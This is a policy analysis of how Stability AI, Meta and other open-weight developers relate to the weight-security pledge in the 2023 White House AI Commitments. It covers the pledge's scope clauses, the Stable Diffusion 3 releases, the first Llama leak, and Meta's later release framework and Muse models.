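# Stability AI, Meta and other open-weight developers under the 2023 White House AI Commitments

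## What the pledge said about model weights and which open-weight developers signed it

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary promises about the safety and security of their systems. Eight more companies made nearly identical promises that September. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They describe these promises (the Commitments) as the first major ones that top AI companies made to governments.

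The third of the eight commitments covers the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained AI model. Signatories promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" against theft, leaks and insider threats. Several signatories have also made model weights free to download, including Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Meta, which owns Facebook. Whether a company can promise to protect weights and also publish them depends a good deal on the pledge's wording.

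### Weights, downloads and API access

Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described an AI model's weights as a software file of billions to trillions of numbers that represent the connections between the model's artificial neurons. His explanation appears in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary on the July announcement. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text or images, measure its errors, and adjust the weights to reduce them. Fist put the cost of training a leading system at tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Anyone with a copy of the finished file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

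Most commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access. Customers send requests and receive answers, but never get the weights themselves. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or replace the model with a corrected one. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for the public to download, and cannot recall copies that people have already made. It may attach a licence that restricts use, and it may withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is a looser standard than "open-source" in the strict sense. In 2023 many writers, including the CNAS researchers, used "open-source" for both.

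Releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. A developer can train a model to refuse to give bomb-making instructions, for example, but Fist pointed out that anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Paul Scharre, his colleague at CNAS, noted that an uncensored version of one variant of Meta's Llama 2 appeared online within a day of release. Flaws are also harder to fix. When an outsider reports a flaw in a model behind an API, the developer can fix it for every user at once. Michael Depp, also of CNAS, observed that users of a downloaded model have to patch their own copies, and that a carelessly handled report can alert attackers to the weakness.

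### The eight promises and the wording on weights

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July text. Signatories promised to red-team their models, deliberately trying to make them misbehave, with outside experts taking part. They promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect model weights, and to reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to develop watermarks or provenance data to identify AI-made sound and images, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to prioritize research on harms such as bias and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

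The weight-security pledge is one heading and one short paragraph, the same in July and September. It contains four duties:

- Treat unreleased weights, for models in scope, as "core intellectual property".
- Limit access to people "whose job function requires it".
- Set up a "robust insider threat detection program", on a par with the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets.
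- Store and work with the weights in an environment secure enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

"Unreleased" is one of the two words in this list that matter most for open-weight developers. The heading refers to "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but the duties under it apply only to unreleased ones. They begin once a model in scope exists and end the day its developer publishes the weights. A company that sells API access without publishing the weights has these duties for as long as it keeps them, while a company that publishes its weights may have the duties for only a few months per model.

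The other word is "unsanctioned", which implies that some releases are sanctioned. It covers stolen weights and employee leaks, but the pledge does not prohibit releases that the company itself has approved.

The fact sheets that the White House issued alongside the full texts contain a sentence about releasing weights that is missing from the full texts. In both the July sheet, which survives in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the September sheet, the companies agree that it is vital for weights to be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". According to Fist, this was the announcement's only reference to open-source AI.

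The condition is weak because "considered" requires only that somebody think about security before release, and "intended" rules out only theft and accident, which the pledge already covered. A company could find the risks serious, publish the weights anyway, and still comply with the wording. Scharre called the line "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments".

The pledge contains no test for when releasing weights is acceptable. Soon after the July announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that it gave no details on how companies should decide to release weights on purpose. They were not surprised, since Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most of the other July signatories were reluctant to. They also found no explicit link between red-teaming and the decision to deploy.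 The signatories left open whether senior managers must see the results before approving a launch, and whether outside experts get to test the final version or only an earlier one that may still change. They did promise to publish the safety evaluations for significant new models in scope, so readers might learn what the testers found, but not why the company judged the findings good enough.

### Two scope clauses

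Five of the eight promises, including the weight-security pledge, refer to models or systems "in scope". A separate sentence, the scope clause, defines which ones are in scope. The White House rewrote that clause between the two rounds.

The July clause covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of the frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. No Meta model is on the list, although Llama 2 had come out the same week. Fist concluded that a new system no more capable than GPT-4 fell outside the promises, and that narrow, specialised systems probably did too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise told clients, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, that the promises would apply only to the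 next generation of models.

The September clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers generative models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company." The benchmark is each signatory's own most advanced model, no longer the industry frontier.

The difference is large for a small developer, which might never come near the frontier but would still be bound by the September clause each time it improved on its own best model. Suppose a single score could rank all models, and the world's best scored 90 while a small company's best scored 40. If the company then trained a model that scored 55, the July clause would not cover it, and the company could leave the weights unsecured without breaking the pledge. The September clause would cover the model because it scored above 40, and all four duties would apply until release.

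That is probably why the White House changed the wording. According to Fist, the seven companies that signed in July already included most of the developers able to build frontier models. If the eight September companies had signed the July clause, much of their pledge might never have applied to anything they made.

Under the September clause, the scoped promises also don't cover a smaller or cheaper model that is weaker than the company's own flagship. The clause drops the separate benchmark for image models that the July version had. Stability AI has made both image and language models, and the clause doesn't specify which of them counts as its "most advanced".

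Neither the July nor the September version defines "current". If it means current at the time of signing, the July threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 in 2023, and most large new models from the July signatories now exceed it and are covered. If the threshold moves with the industry, the July version covers only a model that beats every other model, so a company that stays slightly behind the leader is never bound. The ambiguity matters less in the September version, because a company's new flagship beats its old one on either reading.

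The September text also includes a sentence that is not in the July text. It recognises that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" according to their role in developing AI, and that managing risk under each promise depends on what each system can do. A developer could cite this to argue for lighter duties for a less capable model. The sentence is too general to settle any particular case, and it does not mention publishing weights.

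### The signatories that publish weights

The July signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported on 26 July 2024 that Apple had also signed, but did not specify which scope clause Apple had accepted.

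At least eight of the 16 have published model weights:

| Company | Round | New models measured against | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July 2023 | Industry frontier | Llama (Llama 2 in July 2023) |
| Google (in part) | July 2023 | Industry frontier | Gemma |
| Microsoft (in part) | July 2023 | Industry frontier | Phi |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Its own best model | Stable Diffusion |
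| Nvidia | September 2023 | Its own best model | Nemotron |
| IBM | September 2023 | Its own best model | Granite |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Its own best model | Command R |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | Its own best model | CodeGen |

The table lists Google as only partly an open-weight developer because it publishes the smaller Gemma models but keeps its flagship, Gemini, behind an API. The weight-security pledge applies to Gemini as it would to any closed developer's model. Microsoft likewise publishes its small Phi models while selling access to larger ones.

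Five of the eight open-weight developers signed in September, so most of the group accepted a clause that applies to a company however far it is from the frontier. Meta, the largest company with a policy of openly releasing its leading models, accepted a different clause that might not cover its models at all.

### Duration and present status

In both texts, the companies say they intend the Commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither text specifies whose regulations would count, so a signatory could argue that a state law or the European Union's AI Act had released it from the Commitments.

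The pledge also has no means of enforcement, though Davis Wright Tremaine saw one indirect route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has treated broken public promises as deceptive before. A company that announced strict protection for its weights and then neglected it might face FTC action. It would be much harder to accuse a company of deception for deliberately publishing its weights, given the fact sheets' wording.

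President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 that built on the Commitments, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order instructed federal agencies, so a president could withdraw it, but the Commitments were the companies' own promises and remained in place. Wang and colleagues also note that the promises "were not undone" when the order was revoked. The Biden White House had treated the two as separate, since it added Apple to the Commitments while the order was in force.

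Whether the companies still feel bound is less clear. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 about their plans. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep their promises, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Nvidia was the only one of the eight companies in the table to give a clear answer. IBM replied with a general statement supporting transparency and opposing "burdensome regulations", Salesforce wrote about guardrails for AI agents, and Microsoft declined to comment. The article has no reply from Stability AI or Meta.

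A few months later Anthropic took the 2023 promises off its website. Its co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

No federal regulation has since replaced the Commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new voluntary accord on advanced AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap while Congress remains deadlocked over legislation. The accord is not a regulation, so on the natural reading it does not end the 2023 promises.

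Three of the open-weight developers, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Stability AI did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four covers the theft of model weights or a decision to publish them.

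## Stability AI's case that open release was compatible with the pledge

Stability AI has a straightforward defence against the charge that it promised to guard its weights while giving them away. The weight-security pledge covers the period before a company decides what to do with a model, and the company may decide to publish the weights. An open-weight developer still has reason to guard its weights during that period, because a theft or leak would take away its choice of which version to release, when, after what testing and under which licence. If an employee posted a half-tested model online in March, a tested version published in June could not replace the copies already in circulation.

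The wording fits this reading, since the duties apply to "unreleased" weights and aim to prevent "unsanctioned release". The White House also accepted Stability AI's signature in September 2023, when the company's best-known product was Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download. If officials had wanted the company to stop publishing weights, they would presumably have said so in the text.

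Nobody at Stability AI seems to have made this argument publicly when the company signed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the signature on 12 September, and no company statement from that month appears to address the tension between open release and the pledge. The defence above is therefore an inference from the pledge's wording and the company's later actions.

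In later statements, Stability AI treated openness and the Commitments as parts of one policy without explaining how they fit together. In a post that autumn about the UK's AI Safety Summit, it said it was committed to the safe deployment of open models and had joined the Commitments "to that end". It had favored openness before it signed, urging a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 to "vigorously promote openness in AI".

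### The submission to NTIA

Stability AI's fullest account of its position is *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The company sent it in March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for views on powerful open-weight models. The document lists the Commitments among the company's safety undertakings, along with a British declaration on child sexual abuse and membership of a US research consortium on AI safety. It does not discuss the weight-security pledge itself.

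*Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, by Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, put downloads of the company's models at over 100 million in November 2023. The company's figure for February 2024 was over 150 million. Outside developers had also published 2,036 altered versions of SDXL, then one of its main image models. Stability AI could not recall any of these copies.

Stability AI argued that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults, correct its biases by fine-tuning and run it without sending private data to a supplier. Small firms also avoid the cost of training, which the company put at nearly $5 million for a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The inspection argument is the one most directly related to the Commitments. Signatories promised to advance safety research, including research on how AI systems reach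 their decisions, and a university that has the weights can do much more of that work than one with only API access.

The same access allows people to remove safeguards. Stability AI knew this and asked the US AI Safety Institute to study how well models withstand "malicious fine-tuning".

Stability AI also argued that publication is the default for software. US export rules generally do not restrict unclassified technology that is already public, and American courts have been suspicious of rules that require a licence before publication. Brooks had told senators that existing AI should remain "a presumptively open technology". If openness was the default, a security pledge would need clearer language than the word "unreleased" to prohibit open release.

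In its fact sheets, the White House asked companies to consider security risks before releasing weights, but did not specify how. Stability AI proposed something closer to a test in its NTIA submission, although it was meant for policymakers weighing regulation. Stability AI said they should estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse from what a model can realistically do, then measure how far technical and legal safeguards reduce it. They should then judge whether the remaining risk justifies intervention, and weigh the harm a restriction would do to transparency, competition and security.

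A developer could follow the same steps before publishing a model. The submission describes Stability AI's safeguards but gives no estimate of how often they fail, so a reader cannot complete the second step for Stable Diffusion.

Stability AI also argued that holding weights back gains little time. It told NTIA to assume that open equivalents would quickly follow closed models, and noted that Stable Diffusion had approached the performance of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 within about four months. This example is a weaker defence of publishing than it looks, because the open equivalent was Stable Diffusion itself. The gap closed quickly partly because developers like Stability AI chose to close it.

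### Four layers of defence

The submission includes a concession that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, such as deceptive or unlawful deepfakes. Stability AI's answer was that no single safeguard has to hold, because there are four layers:

- Model: before release, the developer removes unsafe material from the training data, fine-tunes the model to behave better, publishes its known limitations and attaches a licence that prohibits harmful uses.
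- Deployer: whoever runs the model as a service blocks unsafe requests and unsafe results. Stability AI does this on its own services.
- User: laws on fraud, defamation, harassment and the like apply to people who misuse AI, as they do to anyone else.
- Platform: social networks and search engines detect harmful content and limit its spread, however people made it.

Publishing the weights affects some of these layers more than others. Filtering the training data is probably affected least, since a model trained without a type of image is worse at making it, although fine-tuning on such images can restore the ability. The deployer layer can disappear completely, because someone who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer is both deployer and user, and a person who intends to make abusive images will not install a filter against them.

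Legal remedies mostly come after the harm, and only where a suitable law exists. Stability AI itself pointed out in 2024 that distributing intimate images without consent was not a federal crime, though Congress made it one in 2025. Platforms can act against content posted publicly, but they have little control over images shared privately.

With API access, Stability AI runs the first two layers itself and can strengthen them after an incident. Once the weights are public, it controls only what it did to the model before release. The submission acknowledges that upstream developers "may have limited visibility or control over downstream activity", but still describes the layers together as "an effective defense". Without failure rates, it is easier to accept the more cautious claim in Brooks's written Senate statement that "no mitigation is watertight".

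The weight-security pledge does not require a published model to be hard to misuse, so none of this puts Stability AI in breach, though it does matter to whether the company had good reason to publish.

### When one theft is enough

Stability AI came closest to discussing weight security in paragraph 36 of the submission, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company argued that the distinction between open and closed models may be of limited use for such risks, because "a single instance of theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk". It suggested that regulators might therefore focus on any weights without heightened security, including those of closed models that a company uses only internally.

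This is a fair criticism of rules that cover only publication. A closed developer with poor security could let one capable group obtain a dangerous model, and one group may be enough when the risk is a weapon of mass destruction. It is also a good argument for the weight-security pledge, which addresses that failure.

This argument doesn't support publishing a model so dangerous that even one stolen copy would be unacceptable, because publication would allow millions of free copies with no security controls. It leaves room for open release only below some level of danger. Stability AI could reasonably place an image generator below that level for weapons risks, and it said that evidence of open models adding to such risks was limited. A developer of large language models would need to show that each new model also falls below that level.

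### Stable Diffusion 3, from announcement to download

Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) shows how the pledge would have worked in practice. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024) dates the announcement to 22 February 2024. SD3 was a family of models with 800 million to 8 billion parameters. In *Stable Diffusion 3*, Stability AI called SD3 its most capable text-to-image model and opened a waitlist for a preview, which the company said would help improve "performance and safety ahead of an open release".

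API access followed on 17 April (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Customers could generate images with SD3 and a faster version, SD3 Turbo, but could not download either. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available* promised the weights "in the near future". The company delivered the service with Fireworks AI. Fireworks probably held a copy of the weights on its own servers, in which case Stability AI could keep its promise of a secure environment only if Fireworks was secure too.

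On 12 June the company published the weights of one member of the family, the 2-billion-parameter SD3 Medium. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* refers to "extensive internal and external testing" but gives no results. The release did not include the weights of SD3 Large or SD3 Ultra, which customers could use through hosted services such as the company's own chatbot.

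| Date in 2024 | What Stability AI did | Duties to protect the weights, if the models were in scope |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Announced SD3 and opened a waitlist | Applied to every version |
| 17 April | Sold API access to SD3 and SD3 Turbo | Applied to every version |
| 12 June | Published SD3 Medium | Ended for Medium, continued for the rest |
| 22 October | Published SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Large Turbo | Ended for these two |
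| 29 October | Published SD3.5 Medium | Ended for this model |

For SD3 Medium, the duties ended on 12 June, when the model became public and could no longer be stolen. They had lasted 111 days from the announcement, plus however long the model had existed before that. A theft in May would have been an "unsanctioned release" of the kind the pledge was meant to prevent, even though the company intended to give the model away in June.

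It is less certain whether SD3 was more powerful than the company's own best model, and so in scope. By March 2024 Stability AI also had language models of about 70 billion parameters, which are hard to rank against an image generator. The comparison with its other image models is clearer. Stability AI's *License Update* reported that the company's early tests had found SD3 Medium better than SDXL in most cases. However, users soon complained about badly drawn bodies, and the company admitted "critical quality issues". Stability AI and its users might have disagreed about which of the two models was more powerful overall.

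Stability AI fixed the faults in SD3 Medium by releasing a new model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. It had promised a much improved version within weeks, and SiliconANGLE dates the release to 22 October. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company acknowledged that SD3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards". People who had downloaded the earlier model could keep using it. These were faults of quality, but the company would have had only the same remedy for a safety fault.

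The new release included SD3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters. Stability AI does not appear to have ever released the weights of the original SD3 Large, so on a strict reading of the pledge it still has to protect them. The company could reply that the pledge stopped covering SD3 Large once a better model existed. The pledge does not settle whether a model's status can change in this way.

### Watermarks on the server and in the code

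Signatories to the Commitments also promise to develop "robust" watermarking or provenance data for AI-made sound and images. Stability AI's approach again depends on who runs the model. According to the Stability AI submission, the company adds an invisible watermark and a record of origin to images that customers generate through its API. Customers cannot prevent this, because the company marks the images before sending them.

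For open models, Stability AI includes a watermarking module by default in the code it publishes alongside the weights, "so that deployers can easily implement these watermarks". But users run the code on their own machines, so they can delete the module or use different software with the same weights. The default will watermark images from people who are careless or have nothing to hide, but it will not stop anyone determined to pass off a fake as real.

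This also weakens the platform layer, because a social network cannot detect a mark that the user never applied. Stability AI suggested in a footnote that a missing mark could be a signal, so a platform might review realistic images from new accounts by default. But a missing mark reveals very little until most cameras and image tools attach trustworthy records.

The watermarking pledge applies to content from a company's "publicly available systems", and Stability AI could argue that its API is such a system while a file of weights is only a component. If downloadable models also count as systems, a watermarking module that the user can remove or switch off is hard to reconcile with the pledge's word "robust".

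### Releases and licences since 2024

Stability AI's leadership changed while the company was preparing to release SD3. The founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive and left the board in March 2024, according to the research service SPEEDA Edge, and Prem Akkaraju took over in June. The company has since narrowed its focus to professional creators in music, gaming and entertainment, according to *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026), which also reported that the three largest record companies and the games publisher Electronic Arts had joined a $76 million funding round that August.

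Stability AI still publishes weights for some of its models, but not all. In May 2025 it released Stable Audio Open Small, a sound generator that runs on smartphones, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*. On 20 May 2026 it launched the four models of Stable Audio 3.0. Three of them are open-weight, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. The fourth, Large, is the biggest, with 2.7 billion parameters compared with 1.4 billion for Medium.

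The European Open Source AI Index lists SD3.5 Large, from October 2024, as the latest Stable Diffusion image model. When Stability AI brought that model to Microsoft's Azure cloud, it also offered two products there, Stable Image Ultra and Stable Image Core. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is Now Available on Microsoft Azure AI Foundry* described these two products as "our most advanced technology".

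Stability AI has simplified its licences since it released SD3 Medium. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) reported that the model originally had a free licence for non-commercial research and a paid one for small businesses, from $20 a month. After complaints, the company replaced these in July 2024 with a Community License, which is free for research, non-commercial use and businesses with annual revenue up to $1 million. Larger businesses need an enterprise licence for commercial use. eWeek's *Stability AI Releases Stable Audio 3.0 for Longer AI Songs* reports that the $1 million threshold also applies to Stable Audio 3.0. The Community License bans illegal uses and lets the company object to breaches it discovers, but gives it no technical means of stopping them.

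Stable Audio 3.0 Large is available through the API, and enterprise customers can also run it on their own machines. The pledge does not seem to account for this second arrangement, in which the weights leave Stability AI's premises but the public cannot download them. If giving a client a copy counts as release, the duties end with the first sale. If it doesn't, Stability AI must ensure that every such client guards the weights as carefully as it would itself. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the pledge better, because a leak from a record label's server would put the weights on the internet just as a leak from Stability AI's own would.

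## Meta's position and how it differed from Stability AI's

Meta could use the same defence as Stability AI, that the pledge covers weights only until their owner publishes them, but it had little need to in July 2023. It released Llama 2, a family of language models, on 18 July, free for researchers and for most commercial use, and signed the Commitments three days later. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the Commitments as a first step towards guardrails for AI, and the Llama 2 weights stayed online.

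### Llama 2 and the July scope clause

The clause Meta signed covers only models more powerful overall than any already released, and it lists GPT-4 among those released models. Llama 2 was not more powerful than GPT-4, and Meta acknowledged a large gap between the two in its paper on Llama 2, even for the largest version. So even if Meta had signed a month earlier, while Llama 2 was still private, the pledge would not have required the company to secure the model's weights.

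The promise to red-team major new models has the same limit, so it did not require Meta to test Llama 2 before publishing it. The Llama 2 paper nevertheless describes red-teaming by more than 350 people, including specialists in areas such as cybersecurity and election fraud.

Under the clause that Stability AI signed in September, by contrast, Meta would have had to protect Llama 2's weights until release day, because the model was stronger than the first Llama, Meta's previous best.

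### The leak of the first Llama

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama, which had up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers whose applications it approved. Within days somebody put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help outside researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they wrote that Meta "should have known" that Llama would spread, and that the company appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment. As an example of Llama's weak safeguards, they said it complied when asked to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for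 money, while ChatGPT refused.

The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what had stopped those researchers from passing the weights on. They also asked whether Meta had considered API access instead, and whether it had guidelines on when a model should stay private. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

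The leak was an "unsanctioned release" in the pledge's terms, because Meta had approved access for certain researchers but not the public. The pledge addresses this kind of failure, although it came too late to apply and probably would not have covered Llama anyway. A company that limited access to staff whose jobs required it could not have sent copies to outside researchers. Its insider threat programme would not have covered those researchers' computers.

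Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2. This time the company had chosen the version, tested it and attached a licence, and there had been no security failure. But a scam written with Llama does the same harm whether the scammer's copy came from a leak or from Meta's website, and Meta could not recall the weights in either case. Much of the senators' complaint therefore also applied to planned publication, and the Commitments did not resolve their question about guidelines.

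### How the two companies compare

Stability AI made a broader commitment than Meta with far fewer resources. Meta trained its newest models in its own gigawatt-scale data centre, while Stability AI's August 2026 funding round raised $76 million. Stability AI also relied on another company, Fireworks AI, to deliver SD3 to customers.

Meta's and Stability AI's models lend themselves to different kinds of misuse. In their letter, the senators noted that people had used Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic deepfakes of real people, and feared that Llama would help with spam, fraud, malware and harassment. An image generator far behind the frontier can still cause serious harm, because a deepfake only has to be convincing. The gravest risks from language models, such as help with biological weapons, depend more on general ability. A threshold at the industry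 frontier suits those risks reasonably well, but it would miss most of the harm from image models.

Openness also served the two businesses differently. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, Llama gave Meta influence over other developers while rivals earned more by selling access. Zuckerberg also argued that publishing a model sacrifices little advantage, because the field is so competitive that the next best models are close behind. Stability AI's models are its main product. Free downloads bring it users, but it needs some of them to pay, so its licence charges businesses above a revenue threshold.

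Meta made further safety promises in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Stability AI was not among the original signatories. The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also repeated, almost word for word, the White House promise about proprietary and unreleased weights.

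Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that Meta was absent when four other July signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Meta later joined, and Wang and colleagues list the forum's six members, including Meta but not Stability AI.

### Meta's own test for releasing weights

The Seoul promises led companies to publish safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta's as one of twelve. In April 2026, Meta replaced the first version of its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases.

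Under the framework, Meta first records how it plans to deploy a model, with "open release" as one of five options. Staff then usually test a version without safety measures to see how dangerous the model could be. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a risk level, which determines the safeguards the model needs. After adding these, the company assesses the remaining risk, and one of the two officials approves the release or asks for more work.

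The framework gives Meta a release test, which the Commitments lack, although Meta writes the test, applies it and judges the result itself. The framework also fills a gap that critics had found. A year after the July 2023 signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk that the Commitments name. Meta has since tested its first Muse model for dangerous autonomy and concluded that the model lacked the abilities required for it.

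The framework requires a report for each frontier release, including an overview of how Meta protects weights from outside and inside threats. The overview covers nearly the same subject as the White House pledge, but it may not be enough for an outsider to judge whether the protection works.

### From Llama to Muse

In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version it described as competitive with GPT-4. Zuckerberg defended open release in a letter the same day, writing that open models would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as quoted in Fortune (2025). According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he also argued that open models are safer because, if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. This argument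 is plausible for spam or fraud, where defenders can filter at scale, but less reassuring for a biological weapon, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

The letter also predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. If they had, even the narrowest reading of the July clause would have covered them. Meta would have had to protect the weights until release, but could then have published them without breaking the weight-security pledge. Meta's models never reached that position, and Nolan describes its recent ones as falling short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

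Zuckerberg had always allowed for exceptions to open release. In 2024 he said on a podcast that AI might become unsafe to publish if its capabilities changed significantly. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The news story *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* treated this as a shift, because openness had been Llama's main selling point.

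The shift became visible in April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. In August it partly reversed course by releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and promising to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that the United States needed strong open models to compete with China's, and that a few institutions should not control superintelligence.

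| Muse model | Launched in 2026 | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open weights |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August | Closed at first, weights published on 15 October |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed, with no decision on the weights at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | API or Meta's coding product |
| Muse Ember | November | API |

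Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own, and that the model had met the framework's thresholds for release. The licence is free for many developers but limits commercial use. Meta published a model card with the weights and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. A late report matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still change it if readers find a problem.

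Three days earlier, Meta had launched the Muse Wonder series, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models". Meta now publishes the weights of some strong models but withholds those of its strongest. It also withholds the weights of its smallest model, Muse Ember, which Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) offers through the API at $0.10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads). Safety alone would give Meta little reason to withhold that model while publishing one with 816 billion parameters. Meta now sells access to models, as its rivals do, and free weights would compete with that business.

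### Whether the pledge now weighs more on Meta

The duties to protect the weights would have ended within months for a Llama model covered by the pledge, but they have no end date for Muse Wonder. In principle, the pledge therefore commits Meta to much more than it did in 2023.

Whether Meta's recent closed models are in scope depends on the word "current" in the July clause. If the threshold is still the best model of July 2023, all of them probably are, even the small Muse Ember. If the threshold moves with the industry, perhaps none are. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), at the launch of Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But the clause requires a model to be more powerful overall, so being competitive with the leader, or leading on some benchmarks as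 Muse Wonder did, is not enough.

Open-weight models would almost never qualify under the moving reading. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models on a leading index on 1 September were closed, and estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. The fixed reading fits the pledge's purpose better, because a thief can do at least as much with stolen weights after a competitor has released a better model.

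The harm from a theft also depends on why the developer withheld the model. If somebody stole Muse Ember, Meta would mainly lose sales. If Meta kept a model private because it was too dangerous to publish, a theft would defeat that precaution. The pledge requires the same protection in both cases, and it describes the weights as intellectual property, which fits the commercial loss better than the danger to the public.

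Meta may still have unreleased weights to protect even if it publishes a model. It promised on 10 August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but did not release them until 15 October, so a theft in September would have been an unsanctioned release. Meta's extra safety training also suggests that the published weights differ from the ones it had been running on its own servers. If so, the earlier version is still unreleased, and anyone who stole it would get much the same abilities without the added safeguards.

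## The objection that one pledge could not fit open and closed developers

The White House asked for the same promises from companies that keep their models on their own servers and companies that publish their models' weights. Some critics thought the Commitments didn't address whether to publish weights at all. Others thought identical duties were bound to suit some signatories badly.

### A promise without a release test

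Ee and O'Brien said that one of the most notable omissions from the July 2023 announcement was any rule for deciding when to publish weights.

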